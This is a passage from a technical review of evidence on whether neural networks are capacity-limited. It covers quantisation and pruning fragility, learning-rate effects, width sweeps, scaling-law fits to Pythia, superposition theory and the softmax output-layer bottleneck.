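V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. The multiplicity m is a whole number that affects this volume less, and c is a constant.

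If a network has two weights and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within the tolerance ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the excess loss is w₁² and the settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value leaves a quarter of the disc's area but half of the strip's. A sender needs fewer bits to describe a point in the strip, because the second weight can take any value.

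The main theorem concerns n independent samples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code exceeds the length of the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by only

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a term that stays bounded as n grows. The reason is that n samples can only distinguish networks whose average losses differ by about 1/n or more. The sender can therefore set ε in proportion to 1/n, and naming a region of volume V(ε) takes about log(1/V(ε)) bits, which is roughly λ log n. If none of the network's d weights is redundant, λ is d/2. Redundancy makes λ smaller, so the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

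A less formal argument connects this result to rounding. A cell of a grid with spacing h has a volume of h^d. If the cell may be no larger than V(ε), the number of bits needed per weight is about

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

With λ = d/2, one extra bit reduces the increase in loss by a factor of four, as in the rounding formula. But the argument compares only volumes. A cube can have the same volume as a long, thin valley and still stick out of it, so the formula does not guarantee that a real grid is fine enough.

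To test the relation, Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to grids with fewer and fewer values, choosing each grid's range to keep the damage low, and recorded the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since it allows the typical probability of the correct next token to fall by about 40%. They estimated λ separately by sampling weights near the trained ones and averaging the rise in loss.

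Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ generally needed finer grids. For each model, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variance within a chosen range of checkpoints, with those outside the range excluded. The theory predicts a straight line between λ and the number of bits, but the paper describes the observed line in terms of bits in one place and in terms of the number of grid values, which grows exponentially with bits, in another.

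The close fit supports the method of estimating λ, which was the paper's second aim, more than it shows that either quantity counts stored information. Both quantities grew during training, and plotting the required number of grid values against training steps gave similar curves. Anything else that rises steadily during training would correlate with that number too. The two measurements are also similar, because the estimate of λ is based on how much the loss rises when the weights change at random, and rounding is another way of changing them slightly.

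The result also depended on how the researchers compressed the model. When they set the grid's range by the largest weight, the straight-line fits were worse. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the relation flattened late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the curves were too irregular to compare with λ.

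λ describes how precisely the weights must be specified for the solution that training found. Even a perfect measurement of it would not measure capacity, because λ is closer to the numerator of the load than to the denominator. All checkpoints of a Pythia model have the same architecture and the same capacity, so a rise in λ during training suggests that the solution is becoming more complex, but does not show how much capacity is left.

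### Longer training or a falling learning rate

If training fills a network's weights, a network that has trained on more text should be more fragile. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights with GPTQ. The increase in loss, δ, fitted the formula

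δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C a constant. According to this fit, ten times as many tokens multiply the damage by 3.2, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4, somewhat more than the factor of four from the rounding formula. At low enough precision, longer training eventually made the rounded version of the smallest model worse. The pattern was the same with simple rounding to the nearest value and with AWQ, another common method.

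Kumar and colleagues suggest that models compress more information into their weights as they train on more data, so the same disturbance to the weights does more harm. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes, from more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints, that low-bit quantisation does more harm to models trained for longer. These results may mean that networks sensitive to quantisation are close to their capacity.

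Kumar and colleagues also trained models with rounded weights from the start, and the results show that the link is less direct. Lower precision during training raised the final loss as if the model had fewer parameters. But when these models were rounded further after training, their loss rose less than that of ordinary models, apparently because they had learned weights that tolerate rounding. A network can therefore have less effective capacity and also be less sensitive to further rounding.

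The main challenge to the original pattern concerns the learning rate. Most training runs lower it towards the end, and the cosine schedule that Kumar and colleagues used lowers it gradually over the whole run, so a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effect of run length from that of the learning rate by studying models trained at a constant rate for most of the run, with the rate lowered only at the end.

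One of them was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 tokens per parameter. The error from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at first, then stayed roughly flat through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply again only when the learning rate began to fall. With the exponent that Kumar and colleagues fitted, going from 1 to 10 trillion tokens would have tripled the damage, but they caution that their constants depend on the setup.

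SmolLM3's later training also shows that fragility can fall as a model sees more data. The damage from 3-bit rounding fell when the model trained on longer texts, rose during a stage that taught general reasoning, then fell again during fine-tuning and preference training. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models with 160 million parameters. They lowered the learning rate at different points, producing finished models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the rate had fallen, all the models had comparable rounding errors, despite the tenfold difference in data. The same rise during the decay phase appeared with AWQ and LLM.int8, a third quantisation method.

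They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment at two model sizes. With a cosine schedule, rounding damage again grew with the number of training tokens. With a constant learning rate followed by a final decay, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. The 160-million-parameter model did show a slight increase while the rate was constant. The smaller model sees more tokens per parameter on the same data, so its remaining growth is in the direction the formula predicts. The learning-rate schedule explains much of the original pattern but probably not all of it.

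Kumar and colleagues had tested whether the schedule mattered by training their 30-million-parameter model with a linear learning-rate decay instead of a cosine one. The damage still grew with the number of tokens per parameter. This rules out the particular shape of the cosine curve as the cause, but it does not separate the effect of long training from that of low learning rates, because a linear decay also lowers the rate throughout the run.

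Measurements of curvature fit the rounding formula. In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace of the Hessian stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much like the rounding error. In models trained at lower learning rates, rounding changed the weights less but did more damage, because the loss rose more steeply around the minimum. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues hypothesise that a falling learning rate moves the network into a more sharply curved region.

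A network's loss before rounding does not fully determine how much rounding damages it. Models trained at peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses before rounding, but the model with the higher rate suffered less damage. Another experiment kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights of five successive checkpoints. The averaged model had a slightly higher loss than models whose learning rate decayed at the end of training, but a lower loss than theirs after 3-bit rounding. Averaging can thus give a network some of the benefit of a falling learning rate without making it as fragile. These experiments did not measure how many bits each network had stored, so they do not rule out the capacity explanation, in which a network also becomes more fragile because it stores finer detail as its learning rate and loss fall.

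The same concern applies to the comparison between λ and rounding in Pythia, and to part of the evidence from Ouyang and colleagues, because intermediate checkpoints of one training run can differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of data seen.

### Outlier activations

Many methods round activations as well as weights, because this allows faster arithmetic. Their results depend strongly on outliers, which are activations far larger than the rest. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 100, an 8-bit grid that covers them all has a step of about 0.8. Most activations then become −0.8, 0 or 0.8.

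Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that the outliers depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of scale. Earlier work had reported sharp drops in performance after quantisation in models above about 6 billion parameters, which suggested that size caused the fragility. One of the training conditions that matter is weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each training step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, in models with comparable losses, stronger weight decay also reduced the damage when only the weights were rounded, although the learning rate had a larger effect.

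*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) shows how much outliers can matter even when models have nearly the same loss before quantisation. The experiment added gates to the attention layers of OPT models with 125 million parameters. These gates make it easier for an attention head to contribute nothing. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, so lower is better.

| Attention | Largest activation | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 8 bits |
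|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| Gated | 36 | 15.50 | 16.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits raised the standard model's loss by 0.29 and the gated model's by 0.05. The standard model's much greater sensitivity can hardly be due to a lack of capacity, since a small change to the attention layers removed most of that sensitivity and barely affected perplexity before rounding.

Larger models give similar results. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a transformer block that kept outliers low at 7 billion parameters and matched the loss of a standard block. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports an experiment by Park and colleagues on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with the Muon optimiser. This model degraded much less under 4-bit rounding than a comparable model trained with Adam, but it also had a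 different architecture, so the experiment does not show how much the optimiser contributed.

### When pruning and rounding disagree

A network that tolerates rounding may still lose accuracy when pruned. Tamamori found an example in an associative memory, a network that recovers stored patterns from damaged copies. The network had 100 neurons, each either on or off, and stored 300 random patterns. It still reproduced every pattern with 2 bits per weight, but removing the smallest 10% of the weights significantly reduced its accuracy.

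The distribution of the weights may explain this, as most lay near +3 or −3 and few were close to zero. A coarse grid can preserve the difference between the two groups, whereas pruning moves a weight in either group all the way to zero. Tamamori suggests that training pushed the weights away from zero to separate the patterns, while a penalty on large weights kept them from growing further.

A network can also tolerate heavy pruning but fail under low-bit quantisation, which tests how precise the weights must be rather than how many the solution needs, as pruning does. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 990 are zero and 10 must have very precise values. Pruning can remove 99% of the weights without any effect, but a 2-bit grid would be too coarse for the other 10.

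The memory network also provides some evidence that full networks are fragile. It compares its current state with every stored pattern, and Tamamori varied how quickly the measured similarity falls as two patterns become more different. Damage from 2-bit rounding peaked at a setting probably close to the network's storage limit, beyond which even the unrounded network failed. But the setting also affects the size of the weights, which by itself changes the rounding error.

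The network keeps the original patterns separately and uses them in every comparison. Its weights therefore contain only part of the information, so we cannot conclude that 2 bits per weight were enough to store the patterns. A language model has no separate store like this, and its weights do not usually form two groups.

### What tolerance and fragility support

If rounding a network's weights to b bits doesn't change its loss, then b bits per weight, plus a small amount for the grid scales, are enough to specify what it computes. For GPT-2 Small, 4 bits per weight would be about 500 million bits. Tolerance of rounding therefore gives an upper limit on the information the network uses, and it counts against any explanation that depends on very precise weights.

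A network that tolerates quantisation may still have no spare capacity, since even networks full of synthetic facts tolerated rounding to 8 bits. It may also have too few neurons or dimensions.

The switch-like neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2 Small also make tolerance to rounding harder to interpret. A neuron that is clearly on or off will usually stay that way after a small change in its weights. The model might therefore tolerate rounding because it uses switches, in which case its tolerance would not show that it had enough precision for graded responses.

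Fragility shows that a particular solution is sensitive to a particular way of rounding. To connect it with a shortage of bits, researchers have to exclude the other causes:

- **Learning rate.** The networks should have the same peak rate and the same kind of final decay. Finished runs of different lengths make a better comparison than checkpoints from the middle of one run.
- **Quantisation method.** The result should hold for simple rounding and for methods such as GPTQ, and for grids that cover large and small groups of weights. If smaller groups remove the difference between two networks, a few large weights were probably the cause. Rounding only the weights also helps to exclude outlier activations.
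- **Original loss.** The networks should perform about equally well before rounding, since otherwise the more fragile one may simply have learned more that rounding can damage.

Even with these controls, the comparison needs networks that differ in how full they are. Researchers could train copies of one network on sets of invented facts that fill, say, 30%, 60% and 90% of its measured capacity in bits. Each copy would get the same number of training steps, with enough exposures to learn even the largest set, so all of them should recall nearly everything before rounding. If the damage from rounding rises with the load under several quantisation methods, fragility is evidence of how full a network is. If changing the learning-rate schedule at a fixed load makes a larger difference, rounding alone would not show whether a fragile language model is nearly full or has plenty of room.

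## What loss curves across network widths show

Pruning and rounding take capacity away from a trained network, so they give only indirect evidence about whether more capacity would have helped. A width sweep tests this directly, but its result is reliable only if the networks differ in little besides width.

### What to hold fixed

Researchers can widen a transformer's residual stream, its MLPs or both. Doubling the 3,072 neurons in each MLP of GPT-2 Small while keeping its residual stream at 768 entries would test whether the model has too few neurons. Families of released models usually widen both together, so their loss curves cannot show whether too few neurons or too narrow a stream limits the model.

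A width sweep should keep the number of layers the same. If the number of parameters were fixed instead, a transformer of twice the width could have only a quarter of the layers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes at twelve parameter counts, from 300,000 to 50 million. In their fit, the best depth grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count (the exponent was 0.46). A sweep at a fixed parameter count therefore measures the trade-off between width and depth, and the loss can rise with width even if every extra dimension is useful.

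A width sweep that stops early in training can miss a shortage of width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas and colleagues found that wide networks of different widths have the same loss curves early in training, but that differences grow later on harder tasks such as language modelling. Training every network to the same loss, as Schoots and colleagues did before pruning, would remove the difference that a width sweep measures. A reasonable procedure is to train every network on the same examples with the same shape of learning-rate schedule, then repeat the sweep with longer runs to see whether the differences keep growing.

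Researchers should also train several networks at each width, using different random seeds, and report the best run as well as the average loss and its spread. If one narrow network in ten does as well as the wide ones, the narrow architecture has enough capacity, and the other nine runs failed because of optimisation.

### How the learning rate can mislead

The best learning rate usually changes with width. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A neuron with m inputs adds up m such changes, which tend to push its output in the same direction. If m doubles, one step moves the output about twice as far, so the learning rate must be proportional to 1/m to keep the movement constant.

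Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation, or muP, scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the network's width. A learning rate tuned on a narrow network should then suit wider ones. The alternative is to tune the rate separately at every width.

An invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the best achievable loss is 3.8 at width 256, and its excess over 3.0 halves each time the width doubles. The best learning rate also halves with each doubling, and a rate that is off by a factor of 2^k adds 0.05k² to the loss. The last column describes a different task, for which 256 units are already enough and the best achievable loss is 3.0 at every width.

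| Width | Rate tuned at every width | Rate tuned at 256 | Rate tuned at 2,048 | Width irrelevant, rate tuned at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 4.25 | 3.45 |
| 512 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| 1,024 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| 2,048 | 3.10 | 3.55 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

When the learning rate is tuned at width 256, the loss levels off and then rises as width increases, although every doubling of width would lower the loss of a properly tuned network. When the learning rate is tuned at width 2,048, the narrow networks look worse than they are. In the last column, the wrong learning rate alone produces a smooth curve that looks just like one caused by a shortage of capacity.

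### The gain from doubling the width

Researchers usually fit the losses from a width sweep with a floor plus a power of the width m:

L(m) = L∞ + c/m^α

The floor L∞ is the loss that an infinitely wide network would reach. It includes loss from the unpredictability of the data and from whatever the sweep held fixed, such as depth and the amount of training. The constant c describes how large the excess over this floor is, and α describes how quickly it shrinks as width grows.

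If loss follows a curve of this form, it never reaches its floor, so every finite network would do better if it were wider, and an experimenter could measure the improvement with enough seeds. Calling a network capacity-limited is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much extra width would reduce its loss.

The most useful number to report is the gain from doubling the width, L(m) − L(2m), together with the variation between seeds. If each width has n seeds and the losses have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the gain is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). With five seeds per width and standard deviations of 0.01, this is about 0.006. A gain of 0.10 would then be clear, while a gain of 0.01 could easily be chance. A measured gain of zero would make a true gain much above 0.012 unlikely, but it would not prove that width is irrelevant.

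Estimating the distance to the floor requires extrapolation. Suppose three successive doublings of width give losses of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1. The gains are 0.2 and 0.1, so the second is half the first. If later gains keep halving, they add up to 0.1, which puts the floor at 3.0. If the last loss were 3.12 instead, extrapolating from the new ratio of gains would put the floor at 3.07, and if it were 3.08, at 2.90. An error of 0.02 in one measurement therefore moves the estimated floor by up to 0.1.

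A small drop in loss from one increase in width does not rule out a shortage of capacity. In Guo and colleagues' toy model, the loss hardly falls with width while the network is still missing most features. A width sweep should therefore cover several doublings.

### How much loss comes from size and how much from training

A network's loss also depends on how much data it has seen. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of their Chinchilla language models with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

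L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which adding parameters or data cannot remove, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that the original fit gave a β of 0.28, while Besiroglu and colleagues later refit reconstructed data and got 0.37. With a larger β, the data term shrinks faster as training continues, so the value we use affects how much of a heavily trained model's loss we attribute to data.

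Liu and Gore split the parameter term into one part for the width m (the length of the residual stream) and one for the number of layers ℓ:

L = L₀ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3)

They fitted this formula to Pythia and obtained 539 for c_m, 7.26 for c_ℓ and 2,178 for c_D. Pythia-410M has a stream width of 1,024 and 24 layers. It trained for 143,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 286 billion tokens. The three terms are therefore

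- width: 539 / 1,024 ≈ 0.53
- depth: 7.26 / 24 ≈ 0.30
- data: 2,178 / (286 × 10⁹)^(1/3) ≈ 0.33

The reducible loss is about 1.16 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Width and depth account for roughly 70% of it and data for the rest. The same calculation for two larger Pythia models, which trained on the same number of tokens, gives a different balance:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-12B |
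|---|---|---|---|
| Stream width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 5,120 |
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Width term | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Depth term | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Data term | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gain from doubling the width | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

According to this fit, doubling the width of Pythia-410M would reduce its loss almost four times as much as doubling its data. For Pythia-12B, doubling the data would reduce the loss slightly more than doubling the width. Under the definition used here, both models are capacity-limited, but the smaller one is much more so.

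These shares are approximate. Liu and Gore estimated the width and depth constants from only six models, in which width and depth mostly grow together, so the split between the two is less certain than their sum. They also fitted the formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla results. Those constants would give Pythia-410M a reducible loss of only 0.66 nats, because the training text and tokens differ, but width and depth would still account for 75% of it.

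The fit should not be applied to GPT-2 Small, which has the same width and depth as Pythia-160M. Liu and Gore left out Pythia-160M and one other model because their losses did not yet follow the formula.

Liu and Gore argue that the data term comes from the number and size of training steps rather than a shortage of text, because gradients shrink as the model's predictions become more confident. If so, further passes over the same text could reduce it. Either way, this part of the loss does not come from a shortage of capacity.

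### Why overlapping features give a loss proportional to 1/width

The width term in this formula comes from a theory of superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features occur more often than others. They distinguish weak superposition, where the network represents about as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest, from strong superposition, where it represents every feature and the representations overlap.

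Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network ignores and is proportional to the sum of their frequencies. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the features beyond the first m have a total frequency proportional to 1/m^(a−1), where m is the network's width. The shape of the loss curve therefore depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall in the data. With a = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

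Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and the squared error grows with the square of the dot product between two features' directions.

The squared entries of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared entry has the same average, which must be 1/m. We can choose the axes so that a second unit vector lies along one of them, which makes the dot product of the two vectors a single entry of the first. The squared dot product therefore averages 1/m, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m.

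Training cannot do much better than random directions when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound puts the largest overlap at no less than

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, this is 0.0995, almost exactly 1/√100.

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained toy networks with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, lowering the learning rate as the width increased. They used ordinary weight decay to produce weak superposition, and a modified version that pulled the length of each feature's vector towards 1 to produce strong superposition. With strong superposition, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

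The exponent is no longer 1 when feature frequencies fall very steeply. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps as small as the theory requires, so the rarest features overlap more. For a above about 1.5, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 2(a − 1), which they explain only informally.

Changing the weight decay switched the networks between the two regimes, so the shape of a loss curve depends on the training method as well as on the architecture and data. Two networks with the same shortage of dimensions can gain very different amounts from extra width.

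### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues then measured the losses of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), on four collections of text. They fitted all the losses with a single power of the stream width, plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

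Each model's output matrix has one row per token and turns the final stream vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model's loss is proportional to 1/m.

The agreement is good, but released model families do not vary width alone. Their wider models are also deeper, so the exponent of 0.91 reflects both changes. Liu and Gore's later analysis handles this better because it fits width and depth separately to 235 Chinchilla results. When they let the exponents vary, they obtained 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent is close to 1, though about two standard errors below it.

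Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. Measurements of the output matrix support an account of how that matrix represents tokens, but the network's loss also depends on its other layers. A stronger test would use measured interference to predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or feature frequencies.

Their objection is reasonable because other mechanisms also give a loss proportional to 1/width. In one model that Liu and colleagues cite, many units perform the same task with independent errors, and a wider network averages over more units, so the loss falls as 1/width even if no features share a dimension.

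Bahri and colleagues, whose theory Liu and colleagues summarise, give another explanation of how error falls with width. If the dataset is fixed and the width m grows, a network's output fluctuates around that of an infinitely wide network. The fluctuations are typically of size 1/√m, so the squared error they cause is proportional to 1/m. This is called variance-limited scaling.

If the dataset is too large to limit the network, scaling is resolution-limited instead. A larger network then captures the structure of the data more finely, and the exponent depends on the data. For some simple models the exponent is a − 1, the same formula as under weak superposition, but here a describes how quickly the importance of successive patterns in the data falls.

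A gain from width may or may not reflect a shortage of capacity, depending on which of these mechanisms produces it. Under strong superposition it does, because features overlap less in a wider network. In the variance-limited case, the narrow networks may already be able to represent the solution, with their higher loss coming from random error that differs between runs.

### Ensembles and agreement across widths

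An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random seeds, can remove random errors of this kind. Vyas and colleagues found that the variance between seeds falls in proportion to 1/width, as the variance-limited account predicts. But they found that ensembles of narrow networks still do worse than a single wide one. Narrow networks therefore share an error that averaging cannot remove, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width.

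Suppose a network of width 512 has a squared error of 0.10, of which 0.04 is variance between seeds. Averaging four such networks cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.07. If one network of width 1,024 has an error of 0.05, averaging achieves 0.03 of the 0.05 reduction in error without any extra width. The comparison is roughly fair in parameter count, because the four networks together have about as many hidden-layer weights as the wider network.

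The error that remains after averaging is better evidence of a shortage of capacity than the total gain. It is not conclusive, because gradient descent might lead every narrow network to a similar solution that is worse than the best one it can represent.

On simpler tasks, extra width may make no difference. Vyas and colleagues trained networks of realistic width on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of generated images resembling CIFAR-10. Throughout training, networks of different widths had the same loss and made the same predictions for individual test images. Several internal properties, such as the distribution of the inputs to each neuron's nonlinear function, also stayed consistent across large widths.

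Agreement on individual examples is stronger evidence than equal average loss, because two networks can have the same average while making different mistakes. If a narrow network and a much wider one agree this closely and share a structure, a lack of width is unlikely to explain that structure. Researchers still have to check that both networks contain the structure, because *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that neurons with counterparts in other models make up a smaller share of all neurons in larger models.

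The losses of language models of different widths diverge later in training. This fits Liu and Gore's formula, in which the data term falls during training while the width term remains.

### Width, pruning and rounding on the same networks

Most studies use only one of width sweeps, pruning and quantisation, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Characterization of Minimal Deep Learning Architectures*, applied all three to the same kinds of image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks with 1 to 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, convolutional networks with 1 to 32 filters in a single convolutional layer, and small vision transformers with stream widths of 1 to 16. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, in increasing order of difficulty.

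For each combination, they recorded the smallest size at which accuracy became stable from run to run. They then measured how many of the smallest weights they could remove safely, and how much accuracy fell with 8-bit weights and activations. They trained the networks with simulated 8-bit rounding, so the 8-bit test is not a test of post-training quantisation.

| Network | Dataset | Smallest stable size (parameters) | Weights safely removed | Accuracy gap at 8 bits |
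|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 20,000 | 60% | 0.15% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 20,000 | 40% | 1.42% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 2,000,000 | 40% | 7.50% |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 30,000 | 20% | 0.74% |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 30,000 | 20% | 1.10% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 3,000,000 | 5% | 14.80% |
| Vision transformer | MNIST | 5,000 | 20% | 10.66% |
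| Vision transformer | Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 20% | 3.22% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 10% | 4.17% |

The results of the three tests broadly agree for the fully connected and convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks need about a hundred times as many parameters to become stable as they do on MNIST, and they tolerate less pruning and lose more accuracy at 8 bits. Within each type of network, wider versions tolerate more pruning and generally lose less accuracy at 8 bits.

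The agreement is only partial. Fully connected networks tolerated the same amount of pruning on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their stable sizes differed a hundredfold. Rounding hurt the vision transformers most on MNIST, the easiest dataset. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was still rising at the largest width and had reached only about 37%, yet the table lists their stable size as 6,000 parameters. Evidently, a network can give consistent results from run to run even when it is far too small for its task.

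Some of the figures are also uncertain. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the paper's text gives the threshold as 1,000 parameters instead of 20,000. The larger figure is more plausible, because each hidden neuron needs 784 weights for the pixels alone, so 1,000 parameters would allow only one neuron per layer. The convolutional networks' test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is reported as 99.0% to 99.6%. This may be accuracy on the training set, since it is well above what such simple networks usually reach on unseen images.

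Even when the tests agree, their results may share a cause other than capacity. Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage from 8-bit rounding to the margin a network achieves at full precision. Margins are smaller on harder images, and Wang and Bagci found that under many kinds of damage, performance drops first on tasks with small margins. Pruning and rounding could therefore both do more harm on CIFAR-10 even if the networks had spare capacity.

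Another weakness of the width results is that Zheng and colleagues trained networks of every width with the same learning rate, 0.001, for at most 20 epochs. Accuracy in the smallest networks varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs found much better solutions than others with the same architecture. Retuning the learning rate and reporting the best run at each width would show how much of the apparent minimum size is due to capacity rather than training.

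## Testing the output layer of small language models

Widening a transformer's residual stream enlarges every layer at once, so a lower loss doesn't show which layer was too narrow. The output layer is a good place to look for a limit in a single layer, because researchers can change its capacity, measured here in dimensions, without changing the rest of the network.

### A few hundred dimensions for 50,000 tokens

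The output layer has a vector of D weights for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with h, the final vector of the residual stream. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In GPT-2 Small, D is 768 and V is 50,257.

These scores form a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. Each row is computed from a vector with D entries, so the rank is at most D. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every score in a row, which can raise the rank by one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if the true log-probabilities have a rank above D + 1, the model must get the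 probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

Two dimensions and four words are enough to show the problem. Suppose the word vectors are king (1, 1), queen (1, −1), man (−1, 1) and woman (−1, −1), a parallelogram like the one *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives as an example. The vectors for king and woman add up to zero, and so do those for queen and man. Whatever h is, the probabilities therefore satisfy

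p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

If the next word in some context is king or woman with equal probability, the layer cannot make both words more likely than the other two. The best it can do is give each of the four words a probability of 1/4, which results in a loss of 2 bits per prediction instead of 1. Swapping the vectors of queen and woman would solve the problem in this context, but then the layer could no longer make both king and queen more likely than the other two. With a third dimension, it could produce any four positive probabilities.

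The limit is weaker for the single most likely token. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give that token the right probability, to any accuracy and for any vocabulary size. Their construction places the tokens on a circle and points h at the right one. With 50,257 evenly spaced tokens, h would have to be about 640 million units long for the right token to score 5 points more than its neighbours. Such a layer has enough dimensions in theory, but 16-bit numbers are far too coarse for it.

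### Small models that get worse late in training

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training, even on text from the training collection, which they call saturation. Between its best and final checkpoints, Pythia-160M's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.5 to 33.4, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% to 73.4%. On average, the small models' final checkpoints were 8% worse than predicted by a curve fitted to the larger models.

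*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) notes that researchers usually blame saturation on limited capacity, although its causes are poorly understood. Godey and colleagues attribute it more specifically to an output layer with too few dimensions. They examined the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly its weight matrix acts along each of its independent directions. In the small models, these values grew more even during training, until a few large ones abruptly came to dominate at about the time performance fell.

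A lack of dimensions cannot by itself explain why a model gets worse during training. Pythia-160M had the same width at both checkpoints and performed better at the earlier one, so the architecture allows better performance than the later checkpoint reached. A narrow output layer might still make late training unstable, but then other models of the same width should also get worse.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained a model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that its attention layers and MLPs ran in sequence rather than in parallel. Its loss did not rise late in training. A version trained on fewer tokens with smaller batches had an output matrix with a much lower effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, but its loss did not rise either. Neither a narrow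 output layer nor a low effective rank is therefore enough to cause saturation.

Saturation may be specific to the Pythia design. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty Pythia training runs, also reports it in the smaller models, so a single unusual run does not explain it. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the cause is Pythia's use of parallel attention and feed-forward layers, but they did not test this separately. In their 108 models, batch size and weight decay strongly affected the effective rank, and models with a higher rank did not always have a lower loss.

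### How much rank the output layer needs

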